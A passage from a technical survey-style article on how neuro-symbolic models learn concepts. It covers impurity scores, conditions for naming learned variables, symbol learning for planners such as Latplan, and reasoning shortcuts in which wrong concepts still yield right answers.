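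OIS = (2/k) × √(Σᵢⱼ [π(learned)ᵢⱼ − π(true)ᵢⱼ]²)

The second table matters because real concepts are related. If crested birds tend to be large, a good "crest" concept should predict size to some extent, and the score increases only when its predictiveness differs from the expected amount. The score ranges from 0 to 1, and lower is better.

For the four encoders in the robot-arm example, the formula gives 0 for the faithful encoder, 0.25 for the split one, 0.5 for the one that confuses grey with shadow, and 1 for the swapped one, where each symbol predicts only the other's concept. Concept accuracy ranks these encoders in the same order, but the two measures differ when the values are soft.

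Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues demonstrated this with 3,000 artificial examples of five related yes-or-no concepts. In the pure encoding, a concept that was present got a random value between 0.95 and 1, and an absent one got a value between 0 and 0.05. For the impure encoding, they cut each of these ranges into 16 narrow bands, one for every combination of the other four concepts. A threshold at 0.5 gives 100% concept accuracy for both encodings, but in the impure one every value reveals all five concepts. (The concept alignment score would also be 1 for both, since any sensible clustering separates the high values from the low ones.)

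| Measure | Pure encoding | Impure encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle impurity score (lower is better) | 4.69% | 22.58% |
| Niche impurity score (lower is better) | 66.25% | 72.36% |
| Mutual information gap (higher is better) | 99.93% | 99.93% |
| DCI disentanglement (higher is better) | 99.99% | 99.50% |

The last two measures come from research on disentanglement, which tries to make each variable in a representation encode one independent property. Their scores barely reflect the difference. The OIS reflects it more clearly, but 22.58% is low for an encoding in which every value contains all the information. Given the correlations built into the data, perfect predictors would have produced an OIS of about 75%. The small networks evidently recovered only part of the hidden information, so a low OIS may mean that the information is absent or just hard to extract.

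The niche impurity score (NIS) measures information spread over several learned concepts. A classifier is trained to predict each true concept from only the learned concepts whose correlation with it doesn't exceed a threshold. The score is the classifier's AUC, averaged over all true concepts and over thresholds from 0 to 1. A value near 50% means that the remaining learned concepts contain no information about the true ones. Unlike the OIS, the NIS doesn't subtract the information that the true concepts contain about one another, which is probably why even the pure encoding scored 66%. The NIS is more useful for comparing encoders on the same data than for judging a single encoder.

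Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used two experiments with trained CBMs to show why impurity matters. In the first, they gave 75% of the training images a background colour that depended on their class. On clean test images, the model trained on them predicted concepts about as well as a normally trained one but did much worse on the final labels, even though the concepts fully determined those labels. Both of its impurity scores were higher. In the second, they replaced randomly chosen concept predictions with the correct values. This improved the label predictions of a CBM whose activations were probabilities and worsened those of one with unbounded activations. The two models had similar concept accuracy, but the unbounded model had higher impurity scores.

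They also found that supervision did not guarantee purity, since one supervised method, concept whitening, produced concepts at least as impure as those of unsupervised methods. These comparisons cover a few model types on simple artificial data, so they don't establish what level of impurity is safe. Both scores also depend on labels and detect only information about labelled concepts.

### When a person may transfer a name

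Marconato and colleagues formalise their knob game as two conditions for safely giving one of the model's variables the name of a human concept. In their notation, the variable Mⱼ must have the form

Mⱼ = μⱼ(G_π(j), Nⱼ)

where π(j) picks out one human concept G for variable j, μⱼ turns its value into the variable's value, and Nⱼ is independent noise. The first condition (D1) is that Mⱼ stays the same when somebody forcibly changes any other concept while holding G_π(j) fixed. The second (D2) is that, on average over the noise, raising the concept always raises the variable or always lowers it.

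The first condition is equivalent to disentanglement and is not enough by itself. Suppose that size runs from 1 to 5 and that a variable takes the values 3, 1, 5, 2 and 4 for those sizes, whatever the object's colour or position. Each size has its own value, so a decision tree could recover every size. But increasing the size from 1 to 2 lowers the value by two, while increasing it from 1 to 5 raises the value by one. A person who had seen some of the values could not predict the next, and would make mistakes if they assumed that a higher value meant a larger object.

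Many concepts have no natural order. For these, Marconato and colleagues allow a block of variables to represent one concept or a group of related ones. For example, a model might have a separate on-off variable for each colour, or give an object's position as an angle and a distance. Different blocks must stay separate. Within a block, the person must be able to work back from the variables to the concept and predict how the variables will change. A reversible formula may still be too complicated for anyone to follow, so this condition depends on the person as well as the model.

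Human concepts can also affect one another. Heating a piece of metal changes its colour, so changing the model's temperature variable should change its colour variable, but not the reverse. If the model has its own causal rules and they contain no link from temperature to colour, changing the temperature variable directly will not change the colour variable. Each variable is still correctly named, but the model predicts a different effect from the one a person would expect.

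Testing D1 directly requires pairs of images that differ in only one respect. These are easy to make with a program that draws CLEVR scenes but much harder to obtain for photographs. Marconato and colleagues suggest measuring D1 with the interventional robustness score, which is based on such single changes, or with alternatives such as the mutual information gap. The mutual information gap looks risky for soft concepts because the pure and impure encodings received identical scores on it.

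For D2, Marconato and colleagues suggest using a rank correlation to check whether larger changes in a concept go with larger changes in the representation. This can undervalue variables that satisfy D2. If the readings for sizes 1 to 4 are 2, 4, 8 and 16, they always rise with size, but going from size 1 to 3 changes the reading by 6, while the smaller step from 3 to 4 changes it by 8. A simpler option is to fit a linear formula that predicts the concepts from the variables and check that each variable helps to predict only one concept. Passing this test is evidence for both conditions, although the test also undervalues curved relationships. Marconato and colleagues know of no existing measure suited to human concepts that depend on one another.

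Agreement with human concepts doesn't have to be perfect. Small differences in meaning rarely disrupt communication, and an aligned "red" matters more than an aligned "blue" for a model that classifies apples as ripe or unripe. Alignment also makes concepts easier to name. Matching ten independent yes-or-no concepts to an unaligned representation might take up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 labelled examples, while for an aligned one, one change per concept, or ten in all, is enough.

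### Concepts predicted from the wrong part of an image

A model can correctly predict that a lamp has a shade while responding mainly to the lamp's stem. Researchers can check for this if people have marked the shade in the image. In *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026) used the Concept Trustworthiness Score. For each concept that is present and visible, they computed which parts of the image contributed most to its activation and placed a 90 × 90 pixel window around the strongest point. The prediction counts as a hit if the window touches the marked region, and the score is the average hit rate over concepts.

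Yan and colleagues trained a CBM with marked regions as well as concept labels, then removed the training objectives that used the regions. On six datasets, the trustworthiness score fell by 35.1 to 80.6 points. Mean average precision, which measures how well a concept's activations rank images with the concept above images without it, hardly changed. On photographs of household objects, for example, it went from 88.5% to 88.2%, while the trustworthiness score fell from 83.6% to 39.9%. Each version was trained only once, but the differences are too large and consistent to dismiss.

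The window covers about 16% of a 224 × 224 pixel image, so the strongest point can fall outside the marked region and still count as a hit. Yan and colleagues therefore treat the score as an upper bound on stricter tests. The score also can't show whether a model has identified the right concept, since concepts such as "yellow beak" and "curved beak" occupy the same region. On bird photographs, their model scored 98.4% for location, but its mean average precision for concepts was only 32.1%.

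A stricter test checks whether the concept's activation depends on the marked region. Yan and colleagues altered that region in one copy of an image and a comparable region in another, then measured how far the activation fell. In their full model, the average drop for the marked region ranged from 0.20 to 3.26 standard deviations across datasets, while the drop for the comparison region never exceeded 0.21. Without the training objective that encouraged this difference, the drop for the marked region ranged only from 0.10 to 0.84, though the location scores stayed almost the same. A heat map that peaks in the right place is therefore weak evidence that the activation depends on what the image shows there.

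### Judgements by models and people

Marking regions or labelling thousands of concepts by hand is expensive, so some developers use a language model as the judge. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents Steerling-8B, a language model that passes its predictions through a layer with more than 33,000 named concepts. Each concept has a learned vector, which can be used to compute the words that the concept makes most likely. A judge model receives the concept's name, its description and those words, and rates how well they fit from 1 (no relationship) to 5 (unambiguous). The average rating for a random sample of concepts was 3.77.

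Training did not directly tie a concept's vector to suitable words, so the judge's rating did not simply measure what the developers had optimised. But the rating covers only the words a concept promotes. A concept named "cooking" could promote "oven" and "recipe" and still be active in passages about tax law. Madsen and colleagues separately measured whether concepts were active in the right passages by comparing activations with concept labels from an annotation model. In their smaller models, the judge's rating improved mainly with more training text, while concept detection improved mainly with more parameters. With a fixed computing budget, developers would have to trade one kind of agreement against the other.

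When a judge replaces people, it is also unclear whether people would agree with it. Marconato and colleagues point to user studies as the way to test whether a person can follow the relation between a concept and its variables. One established format is the intruder test, in which participants see several images that share a learned concept and one that doesn't, and pick the odd one out. Ghorbani and colleagues used it in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019) for image concepts found by clustering. With six images, a participant who guesses will be right one time in six.

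The choice of intruder affects the result. In the example with 90 grey and 90 red objects, people would easily spot a red object among members of a grey cluster, so this version mostly tests whether the cluster is homogeneous. If the intruder came from another grey cluster, they might do no better than chance, which can reveal that the grey objects were split between clusters.

Asking people to predict activations is more demanding. The split encoder from the robot-arm example turns "grey" on only for grey objects in light. Someone who accepted the name would expect the symbol to be on for all grey objects. They would be right about six of the eight kinds of object and wrong only about grey objects in shadow, which would show them that the name leaves out the lighting. Such studies take time, and the results apply to the kind of people who took part.

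### Similarity within a class

One measure called "concept alignment" requires no human concepts. In *LogicCBMs*, Vemuri, Bellamkonda and colleagues (2025) add a layer of logical operations to a CBM and compare the concept activations of images in the same class. Their score is the average cosine similarity over pairs of images, where 1 means two sets of activations point in the same direction and 0 means they are perpendicular. On the bird dataset, an ordinary CBM scored 0.862 and theirs scored 0.928. On a dataset of animals, the scores were 0.975 and 0.981, a difference within the variation between runs.

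An encoder could get a perfect score by outputting only the class, giving every image of a species the same activations regardless of what the image shows. A faithful encoder can score lower. Vemuri and colleagues motivate their model with the arctic fox, whose fur is white or brown depending on conditions. If half of the foxes are white and the encoder has one concept for each colour, correct activations give an average similarity of about 0.5, while turning on both concepts for every fox would give 1.

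## What does a symbolic task need from its symbols?

A symbolic module receives only the encoder's symbols, so they must contain any information that affects the right answer. A fixed module also requires each symbol to play the role its name has in the rules, while a fitted module can learn those roles from examples. Neither kind requires the symbols to mean what a person would mean by them.

### A condition for each kind of module

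Let x be an input, y(x) its right answer and c(x) the row of symbols that the encoder produces for it. A fitted module can in principle answer every input correctly when, for any two inputs x and x′,

if c(x) = c(x′), then y(x) = y(x′).

Under this condition, a lookup table with one answer for each row of symbols makes no mistakes. Without it, some inputs with different right answers reach the module as the same row, and the module must get at least one of them wrong. The best accuracy that any module could then achieve is

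A = Σₛ P(s) × maxₐ P(a | s)

where P(s) is the probability of row s, and P(a | s) is the probability that a is the right answer for an input with that row. In other words, the module gives each row its most common right answer.

A fixed module comes with a rule r that turns named symbols into an answer. It succeeds when

r(c(x)) = y(x) for every input x.

An encoder that works with a fixed module also works with a fitted one, because r itself can serve as the lookup table, but the reverse doesn't hold. The table below compares four encoders for the robot arm that should pick up grey cubes and leave everything else. There are eight kinds of object, all equally common.

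| Encoder | Symbol values that match human labels, out of 16 | Right answers with the fixed rule, out of 8 | Best possible with a fitted module, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted: "grey" is on for red objects, "cube" for cubes | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Split: "grey" is on for grey objects in light, and a spare symbol for those in shadow | 14 | 7 | 8 |
| Verdict: both symbols are on for grey cubes and off for everything else | 12 | 8 | 8 |
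| Colour-only: "grey" is on for grey objects, "cube" is always on | 12 | 6 | 6 |

The inverted encoder relabels colour and the split encoder over-clusters it. Both keep all the information the task needs, so a fitted module can recover the answers, but the fixed rule gives wrong ones. The verdict encoder has no symbol for grey or for cube, since each of its symbols means "pick this up". Someone who trusted the names would be wrong about grey spheres and red cubes, yet the arm never makes a mistake. The colour-only encoder matches human labels as often as the verdict encoder does and contains one perfect human concept, but no module can get more than six answers right with it, the same score it would get by leaving everything on the table.

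In practice, a fitted module must also be able to represent the lookup table. A decision tree limited to one split can't represent "grey and cube", for example. The module also needs enough examples to fill in the table.

### What task scores record

Final accuracy is the share of inputs that the whole system answers correctly. It is the most direct measure of what a user cares about, but it combines the encoder's faults with the module's. High accuracy also doesn't guarantee that the encoder represents the concepts. An arm that never moves scores 75% in the toy task, and the verdict encoder scores 100% without representing either concept.

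Accuracy after a few examples measures how easily a fitted module can use the symbols. The Sudoku results in *Neural Concept Binder* suggest that over-clustering lowers this accuracy. The score also depends on the learning method, so a decision tree and a linear classifier might rank two encoders differently. The measure does not apply to a fixed module, which is not trained on examples.

Changing the rules tests whether the symbols contain more than the original task required. If the arm must now collect everything grey, the verdict encoder gets six of the eight answers right. Refitting the module doesn't help, because grey spheres and red objects have the same row of symbols. The inverted encoder gets none right with the new fixed rule and all eight after refitting. A score for changed rules therefore means little unless researchers report whether they refitted the module.

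Suppose a test includes one rule for every concept, such as "answer yes when this concept is present". A fixed module can pass all of these only if the encoder produces exactly the ground-truth concepts, so a broad enough set of rules turns a test of task alignment into a test of concept accuracy. A fitted module can pass the same set whenever the encoder gives different combinations of concepts different rows of symbols, whatever those symbols are. Most experiments use only a few rules, so they establish much less than this.

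Running the module on ground-truth concepts helps locate errors. If it fails there, the problem is in the rules, the learning method or the number of examples. In the Sudoku experiments, the module solved every puzzle with ground-truth concepts, so the failures with learned concepts came from the encoders. But learned concepts can sometimes score higher than ground-truth ones, because human labels may leave out something the answer depends on. If the arm had to pick up grey cubes only in light, correct labels for colour and shape would allow at most seven right answers out of eight. The split encoder, with the original rule, would get all eight.

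### Skills that determine which symbols a planner needs

A planner has to identify which symbols hold now and predict which will hold after each action. Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018) argue in *From Skills to Symbols* that their use in planning determines what the symbols must be. They start with an agent that already has some skills, such as picking up a key or opening a lock, and ask what it must know to judge whether a sequence of those skills will work.

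In their account, a skill consists of a controller, a set of states in which the skill can start, and a condition for stopping. A symbol is a name for a set of low-level states, together with a test for whether a state belongs to it. Suppose that an agent begins somewhere in a set of states Z and plans to use skill 1 and then skill 2. It can be certain of completing the plan exactly when

Z ⊆ I₁ and Z₁ ⊆ I₂

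where I₁ and I₂ are the sets of states in which the two skills can start, and Z₁ contains every state in which skill 1 might leave the agent. A longer plan adds one comparison for each further skill. Symbols that can express all the starting sets and all the sets of possible outcomes are therefore sufficient to check any plan. They are also necessary, because the comparisons hold exactly when the plan is feasible, and any other correct check must amount to the same comparisons.

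For a robot that has to fetch a key and open a lock, four yes-or-no symbols are enough: near the key, next to the lock, holding the key, and lock open. The same four work whether the robot moves on a small grid, a large grid or a real floor, because its skills handle the extra detail.

The argument doesn't guarantee a manageable set of symbols, because a skill's outcome could depend on its starting state in an arbitrarily complicated way. Konidaris and colleagues therefore concentrate on skills that bring some variables to a target and leave the others alone. They split skills that don't behave like this, so "walk through the door you are facing", for instance, becomes a separate skill for each door.

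They also distinguish two standards for a planning model. A sound model always predicts exactly the set of states in which the agent could end up. A suitable model may get that set wrong but always correctly predicts which skills the agent can use next. For example, in their first test, a simulated playroom, the hand may stop slightly to the left or right when it moves to a button, depending on where it came from. The model ignores this variation, so its symbol doesn't describe the hand's position exactly, but no skill depends on the variation.

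The playroom has buttons, a light switch, a ball, a bell and a toy monkey. The agent senses it through 33 numbers and has 20 skills. The researchers wrote tests by hand, and a program used them to generate 20 symbols and a full description for a standard planner. The planner took about 3 milliseconds to find a 13-step plan that makes the monkey cry out. The rule for pressing the green button requires symbol1, symbol2 and symbol3, whose tests are easy to read: the hand is over the button, the eye is over the button, and the light is on.

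Learning the same tests from data worked badly, even though the results looked right. One learned boundary for pressing the green button was at 0.046 units instead of the correct 0.05. A person would still call the symbol "hand over the button". But the skill for moving the hand can leave it anywhere within 0.05 units, so some of its possible outcomes fall just outside the learned starting set, and the planner rejects a plan that would work.

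Konidaris and colleagues responded by replacing sets with probability distributions, so that the planner estimates how likely a plan is to work. They tried this on a computer game in which a character climbs ladders and jumps between ledges to fetch treasure. The program learned 30 symbols and 345 action rules from 4,000 uses of nine skills. A standard planner then took 0.18 seconds to work out how to fetch the treasure and return home, which requires at least 42 steps. A person would treat standing on a certain block as one fact, but the program used two symbols for it, one for the horizontal position and one for the vertical. Many of the rules concerned positions the character could never reach, some inside solid concrete, but these were harmless as long as no plan could lead there.

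In the last test, a two-armed robot had to move a bottle between a cupboard and a cooler. The researchers recorded 167 uses of its skills and reduced each state to 30 numbers from depth images, the robot's position and its joint angles. They drew pictures of the states that each learned symbol covered. Symbol0 meant that the robot was at the cooler, symbol1 that it was at the cupboard and symbol5 that the cupboard was open. Symbol3 meant only that the arms were in their resting position. The robot returned its arms there after every skill unless it was holding something, so symbol3 in effect meant that both hands were free. The learned rules also wrongly included a 4% chance that driving to the cupboard would flip a light switch, an error caused by compressing the images.

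Most of these symbols are readable, but this doesn't show that planning by itself leads to human concepts, because the symbols a robot needs depend on its skills, and stranger skills would require stranger ones. People had programmed this robot's skills, including one for opening the cupboard, so its actions already depended on whether the cupboard was open.

The symbols may also have to change when the skills do. Konidaris (2015), in *Constructing Abstraction Hierarchies Using a Skill-Symbol Loop*, points out that adding high-level skills must lead to a new representation. In his method, an agent learns skills, builds symbols for them, learns further skills in terms of those symbols, and repeats the process. *Learning Portable Representations* raises the related objection that the 2018 method's symbols do not generalise beyond the task in which the agent learned them.

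### Latplan and its unreadable bits

*Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space* (Asai and Fukunaga, 2017) introduced Latplan, which starts without skills, labels or the rules of a puzzle. It learns from pairs of images that show a puzzle before and after a single move. The first version worked on images of the 8-puzzle (sliding tiles), Towers of Hanoi (moving disks between pegs) and LightsOut, in which pressing a light switches it and its neighbours on or off.

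In Latplan, a network learns to compress each image into a string of bits and to redraw the image from them. These bits are the planner's symbols. Later versions also learn a set of actions. Each action can be taken only when certain bits have the required values, and taking it changes some of the bits. To solve a puzzle, Latplan converts pictures of the start and the goal into bits, and an ordinary planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from one to the other. The network then draws each step.

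In *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space*, the journal version, Asai, Kajino and colleagues (2021) tested Latplan on six kinds of puzzle. They gave the planner 40 problems for each row of the table and wrote a program for each puzzle to check whether the drawn moves were legal. The results are for the newest version of Latplan with the search method that solved the most problems.

| Puzzle | Plans found, out of 40 | Valid plans | Valid plans of the shortest length |
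|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 34 | 33 | not measured |
| LightsOut | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| LightsOut with a swirled image | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 15-puzzle made from a photograph | 40 | 32 | 32 |
| 8-puzzle with handwritten digits | 40 | 39 | 6 |
| The same 8-puzzle with random goals | 36 | 33 | 11 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 40 | 39 | 38 |

Latplan found valid plans for 256 of the 280 problems, or 91%. This figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers trained networks with 30 combinations of settings and, for each puzzle, counted only the one that produced the most valid plans. The planner's guarantees apply only to the learned bits. Its search always returns a shortest plan in terms of the learned actions, so the extra moves in the 8-puzzle must come from the learned symbols and actions.

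#### Two codes for one state

At first, the same image, or two nearly identical ones, could produce different bits. Asai and colleagues call this the symbol stability problem. The part of the network that redraws images learned to ignore bits that carried no information, so their values could change at random without making the redrawn images worse.

The condition for a fitted module allows such bits, because it requires only that different answers have different symbols. But a planner treats every new string of bits as a new state, so ten free bits could turn one arrangement of tiles into as many as 1,024 states. This is over-clustering applied to whole states, and it may make the search examine the same arrangement repeatedly. There may even be no path to the goal, because an action may lead to one version of a state while the next action starts from another.

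The researchers removed the random sampling from the trained network and changed an assumption used in training. The default assumption, that each bit is equally likely to be on or off, encourages unused bits to vary. They set the assumed probability of "on" to 10%, so that a bit would usually stay off unless something in the image turned it on.

With the newest version and the same search method, changing the assumed probability raised the number of valid plans from 248 to 256. With the previous version, it raised the number from 188 to 213. The gain was clearest in Sokoban, where the newest version went from 32 valid plans to 39, although the default assumption had produced the better training score. An encoder that describes images better can therefore supply a planner with worse symbols. With noise added to the images, however, the change gave the newest version almost no advantage (238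 valid plans against 236).

#### What people could read

Latplan presents its plans as pictures because people could not read the bits themselves. Asai and colleagues acknowledge that a bit may not stand for anything a person would recognise. *Plausibility-Based Heuristics for Latent Space Classical Planning* (2023) also relies on pictures, since neither a person nor a robot can directly carry out a plan written in bits. The pictures let a user check the moves but don't show why the planner treated a move as possible.

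The codes were also longer than necessary. Nineteen bits can distinguish every arrangement of the 8-puzzle, but one trained network used 225. For LightsOut, which needs only 25 bits, another used 35. Standard search strategies, developed for planning problems written by people, still reduced the number of states the planner had to examine. Asai and colleagues suggest that the learned problems may share some structure with human-written ones, or that the strategies don't depend on that structure.

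Unreadable symbols limit what a user can ask for. Latplan needs a picture of the complete goal, so a user can't tell it to put tiles 0, 1 and 2 in the right places and ignore the rest. Asai and colleagues leave such partial goals to future work. With a readable symbol for each tile's position, a partial goal would be a short list of conditions. Latplan's learned bits don't transfer well either. Adding a block requires training from scratch, and Latplan fails if a digit in the starting image is rotated. It also had a low success rate on a version of Towers of Hanoi with four disks and four pegs, even though the puzzle has only 256 possible states. This may be because some positions, such as the smallest disk high up in the picture, were rare in the training data.

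### Predicates for robot planning

A predicate is a symbol with places for objects, such as Holding(cup), so it can apply to a new cup without retraining. Robots often use predicates in bilevel planning, where a task planner chooses the steps, such as "pick up the cup", and a second program chooses the continuous details, such as the angle of the grip. Predicate invention is the search for predicates that let a robot plan this way.

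*Predicate Invention for Bilevel Planning* (2022) defines a good set of predicates by how well it supports planning, regardless of whether the predicates match human concepts. Ideally, planning with the set should be fast and successful on the tasks that the robot will meet. Measuring this directly would mean training new networks and running the planner for every candidate set. The method instead uses demonstrations to estimate how long planning would take, and searches for predicates that reduce the estimate.

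*Bilevel Learning for Bilevel Planning* (2025) gives examples of such predicates, with labels like P2_1 and P2_2. A person interprets them by seeing which actions use them. In one robot task, actions such as looking at a target and walking onto something make P2_1 and P2_2 true, and both must be true before the robot can drop an object. Another predicate, P1_1, must be true for the robot to pick something up, and grasping makes it false, so every "pick" comes before the "grasp". A reader can learn this order without learning what P1_1 detects in the world.

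Several recent systems use foundation models (large pretrained models) to suggest predicates. In *ExoPredicator* (2025), a vision-language model proposes a small set of named concepts that might help with planning, based on a record of a robot's behaviour. The system then keeps the subset with the best planning score. A subset scores well if it lets the planner use few resources to find plans similar to successful demonstrations. Selection therefore depends on usefulness for planning, although names affect which concepts are proposed. *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (2025) also uses such models' prior knowledge, aiming to reduce the planning knowledge that people have to write by hand.

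*SkillWrapper* (2025) asks a model to compare contrasting pairs of a robot's actions and invent a predicate that explains the difference, such as GripperEmpty, PlateIsDirty or LidOff. In a test on 15 images, GPT-5 and the open model Qwen3 were about equally good at judging whether a given predicate was true. GPT-5 was much more reliable at inventing predicates, but that comparison was qualitative, and both models are now more than a year old.

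This comparison can't show whether naming helps or hurts planning, since both models produced named predicates. Names don't affect the search itself, because a classical planner would have the same plans available if LidOff were replaced with P7 throughout the problem. Names can matter earlier, when a model uses what it has learned about lids to suggest the predicate and then uses the word to decide whether the predicate is true in an image. This could help a robot that has few demonstrations. It could also do harm, as the slightly misplaced boundary did in the playroom, if the model applies "off" under different conditions from those in which the robot's skill works.

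Restricting candidates to concepts that people find natural may also exclude useful ones. *ExoPredicator* instructs its model not to propose predicates based purely on pose, meaning an object's position and orientation. But the two-armed robot's symbol for free hands was based purely on arm pose, and the planner relied on it. A language-trained model might have proposed GripperEmpty instead, which is easier to understand and would still be correct if the robot stopped returning its arms to the resting position. To separate the effect of naming from the quality of the suggestions, researchers would have to evaluate named and unnamed candidates with the same demonstrations and selection score, then compare success rates and planning times.

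## How can a model get the symbolic task right with the wrong concepts?

Rules often give the same answer for several combinations of symbols, so an encoder can output the wrong combination every time without changing any answer. Bembenek and Murray's adding network, for example, could read a 3 and a 5 as two 4s and still get the right sum. They also describe a network that misreads every input, which is a pair of handwritten bits. The rule is XOR, which gives 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are equal. Suppose the network classifies every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0. It then reads 0, 1 as 1, 0 and 1, 1 as 0, 0, so bits that differ still differ and equal bits are still equal. In Bembenek and Murray's terms, the model is output correct on every input but never symbol correct.

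More training doesn't help, because training compares only the final answers with the labels, and the flipped network scores as well as the correct one. Bembenek and Murray conclude that for some rules, nobody can tell from the outputs whether a model's symbols are correct, whatever its architecture, training data or training method. This assumes that nobody has other information about the symbols. If developers knew that zeros were more common than ones, for instance, they could spot the flip by counting. Bembenek and Murray also acknowledge that XOR is an extreme case. With many other rules, wrong symbols are more likely to cause wrong answers.

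### One encoder in a car and in an ambulance

In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato and colleagues describe a car that must stop exactly when there is a pedestrian or a red light. Suppose its encoder labels both red lights and pedestrians as "red light" and never outputs "pedestrian". The car still stops whenever it should.

Somebody then installs the same encoder in an ambulance, which may pass a red light in an emergency but must still stop for people.

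| Scene | Symbols that are on | What the car does | What the ambulance should do | What the ambulance does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | none | goes (right) | go | goes |
| Red light only | red light | stops (right) | go | goes |
| Pedestrian only | red light | stops (right) | stop | goes |
| Pedestrian and red light | red light | stops (right) | stop | goes |

The ambulance drives on in both scenes with a person on the road. Its new rule is correct but depends on a distinction that the old rule never used, so the encoder never had to learn it.

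### Counting shortcuts

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, describe reasoning shortcuts as maps from true concepts to predicted ones. Let g be a combination of true concept values, α(g) the combination that the encoder outputs for inputs with those values, and r the rule. The encoder gets every training answer right when

r(α(g)) = r(g) for every g in the training data.

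A correct encoder has α(g) = g. Any other map that meets the condition is a shortcut, so the number of shortcuts is one less than the number of maps that meet the condition. This count assumes that each input determines its true concepts and that the concepts determine the answer.

For XOR, there are four combinations of two bits, and an encoder could map each one to any of the four, giving 4⁴ = 256 possible maps. To keep the answer right, it must map each combination either to itself or to the other combination with the same answer. That leaves 2⁴ = 16 maps, of which 15 are shortcuts. One shortcut flips both bits. Another maps (0, 0) and (1, 1) to (0, 0) and the other two pairs to (0, 1), so the symbols encode only the answer.

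More generally, if M combinations lead to the same answer and all of them occur in training, that answer multiplies the number of valid maps by M^M. The car's rule gives "go" for one combination and "stop" for three, so there are 1 × 3³ = 27 valid maps, of which 26 are shortcuts.

The count covers only encoders that assign their symbols with certainty. An encoder may also divide its probability between several valid maps, for example by giving "red light" and "pedestrian" 50% each whenever it should stop. For systems based on probabilistic logic, Marconato and colleagues proved that every such solution is a mixture of the maps in the count, provided the same two assumptions hold, so if the count is zero, there are no shortcuts of either kind.

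#### A count for four sums

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, analyse a small addition task. One network classifies each handwritten digit separately as 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the training data contain only these sums:

0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5, 2 + 4 = 6.

Let f(d) be the value the network gives to digit d. The first sum forces f(0) = 0, and the second then forces f(1) = 1. The other two sums only require that f(3) = 5 − f(2) and f(4) = 6 − f(2). If f(2) were 0 or 1, f(4) would be at least 5, which is not an available value. So f(2) can be 2, 3 or 4.

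| Handwritten digit | Correct map | Shortcut with f(2) = 3 | Shortcut with f(2) = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Answer for the new sum 3 + 4 | 7 | 5 | 3 |

There are therefore two shortcuts, which get all four training sums right but fail on 3 + 4, even though the rule is still addition. Including 3 + 4 in the training data would have eliminated both.

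### Four causes

The count depends on four things: the rules, the coverage of the training data, the training loss and the encoder.

The rules determine how many combinations share an answer, and therefore how many shortcuts exist. If the car's encoder had to give the right answers under both the ordinary rule and the ambulance rule, only a pedestrian with a red light and a pedestrian without one would still be interchangeable. The number of shortcuts would fall from 26 to 3.

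Gaps in the data have a similar effect to loose rules, since a combination that never occurs in training doesn't constrain the map. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, introduced rsbench, a set of shortcut-prone tasks with a program that counts the shortcuts before any model is trained. For the parity of three bits (whether an odd number of them are 1), the program finds 24 maps when training includes all eight combinations and 192 when it includes just one. Bortolotti and colleagues call all 24 shortcuts, but one is evidently the correct map. The 24 maps combine the six ways to reorder three bits with the four ways to flip an even number of them, and one of these combinations leaves every bit unchanged.

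The loss usually rewards only right answers. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) attributes the problem to training on labels as a proxy for the true concepts, which are unavailable. A model that has reached a shortcut already has the lowest possible loss. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) points out that ordinary gradient-based training then cannot escape the shortcut, though a single labelled image of each digit can distinguish the correct concepts from it.

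The encoder's architecture limits which maps it can learn. The general formula gives 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 valid maps for three-bit parity, rather than 24, because it includes maps where one predicted bit depends on several true bits. For two-bit XOR, a network that classifies each bit separately has only one shortcut, flipping both bits, instead of 15.

When the task is to add any two digits from 0 to 9, classifying each digit separately removes every shortcut. Two 7s must add to 14, and a network that gives both the same value can only get 14 by labelling each one 7. The same argument applies to every other digit. It fails for XOR, because two 0s and two 1s both give 0.

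Marconato and colleagues' survey also describes a version of this argument for models that make some mistakes. Suppose that one network classifies k inputs separately, and that k copies of one concept always lead to a different answer from k copies of another. Then, as the answer error rate approaches zero, the concept error rate is at most a constant times the k-th root of the answer error rate. This guarantee is fairly weak, since with two digits an answer error of 1% is compatible with a concept error of around 10%.

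### Shortcuts as a constraint problem

Takemura and colleagues treat the search for shortcuts as a constraint satisfaction problem, like a Sudoku. The network's outputs are the empty cells, the concept names are the values that can fill them, and the training examples and rules are the constraints. There are no shortcuts when the problem has exactly one solution. They mostly consider one-to-one maps, in which the network uses each concept name exactly once.

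They prove that a unique solution requires a condition called discrimination, which means that swapping any two concept names in a valid map breaks some constraint. If a swap broke no constraint, the swapped map would be a second solution. For example, suppose a network must distinguish the digits 0 to 3 and training contains only the sums 0 + 3 and 1 + 2. Swapping the names 1 and 2 leaves both sums unchanged, so the condition fails. This problem has eight one-to-one solutions.

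But discrimination isn't sufficient. Consider three images, A, B and C, that should receive the values 0, 1 and 2. The constraints require B to be one more than A and C to be one more than B, where counting starts again at 0 after 2. The values 0, 1, 2 satisfy these constraints, but so do 1, 2, 0 and 2, 0, 1. Swapping any two values in any of these solutions breaks a constraint because it reverses the order in which they follow one another, but moving all three along by one place preserves that order. Testing every swap therefore misses shortcuts that move three or more values at once. For ten digits, there are only 45 swaps but more than 3.6 million ways to rearrange them.

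Considering only one-to-one maps also leaves out some shortcuts. In the task with four training sums, only the correct map is one-to-one, so discrimination holds. But an encoder can learn either of the two shortcuts if nothing prevents it from giving two digits the same value or leaving a value unused.

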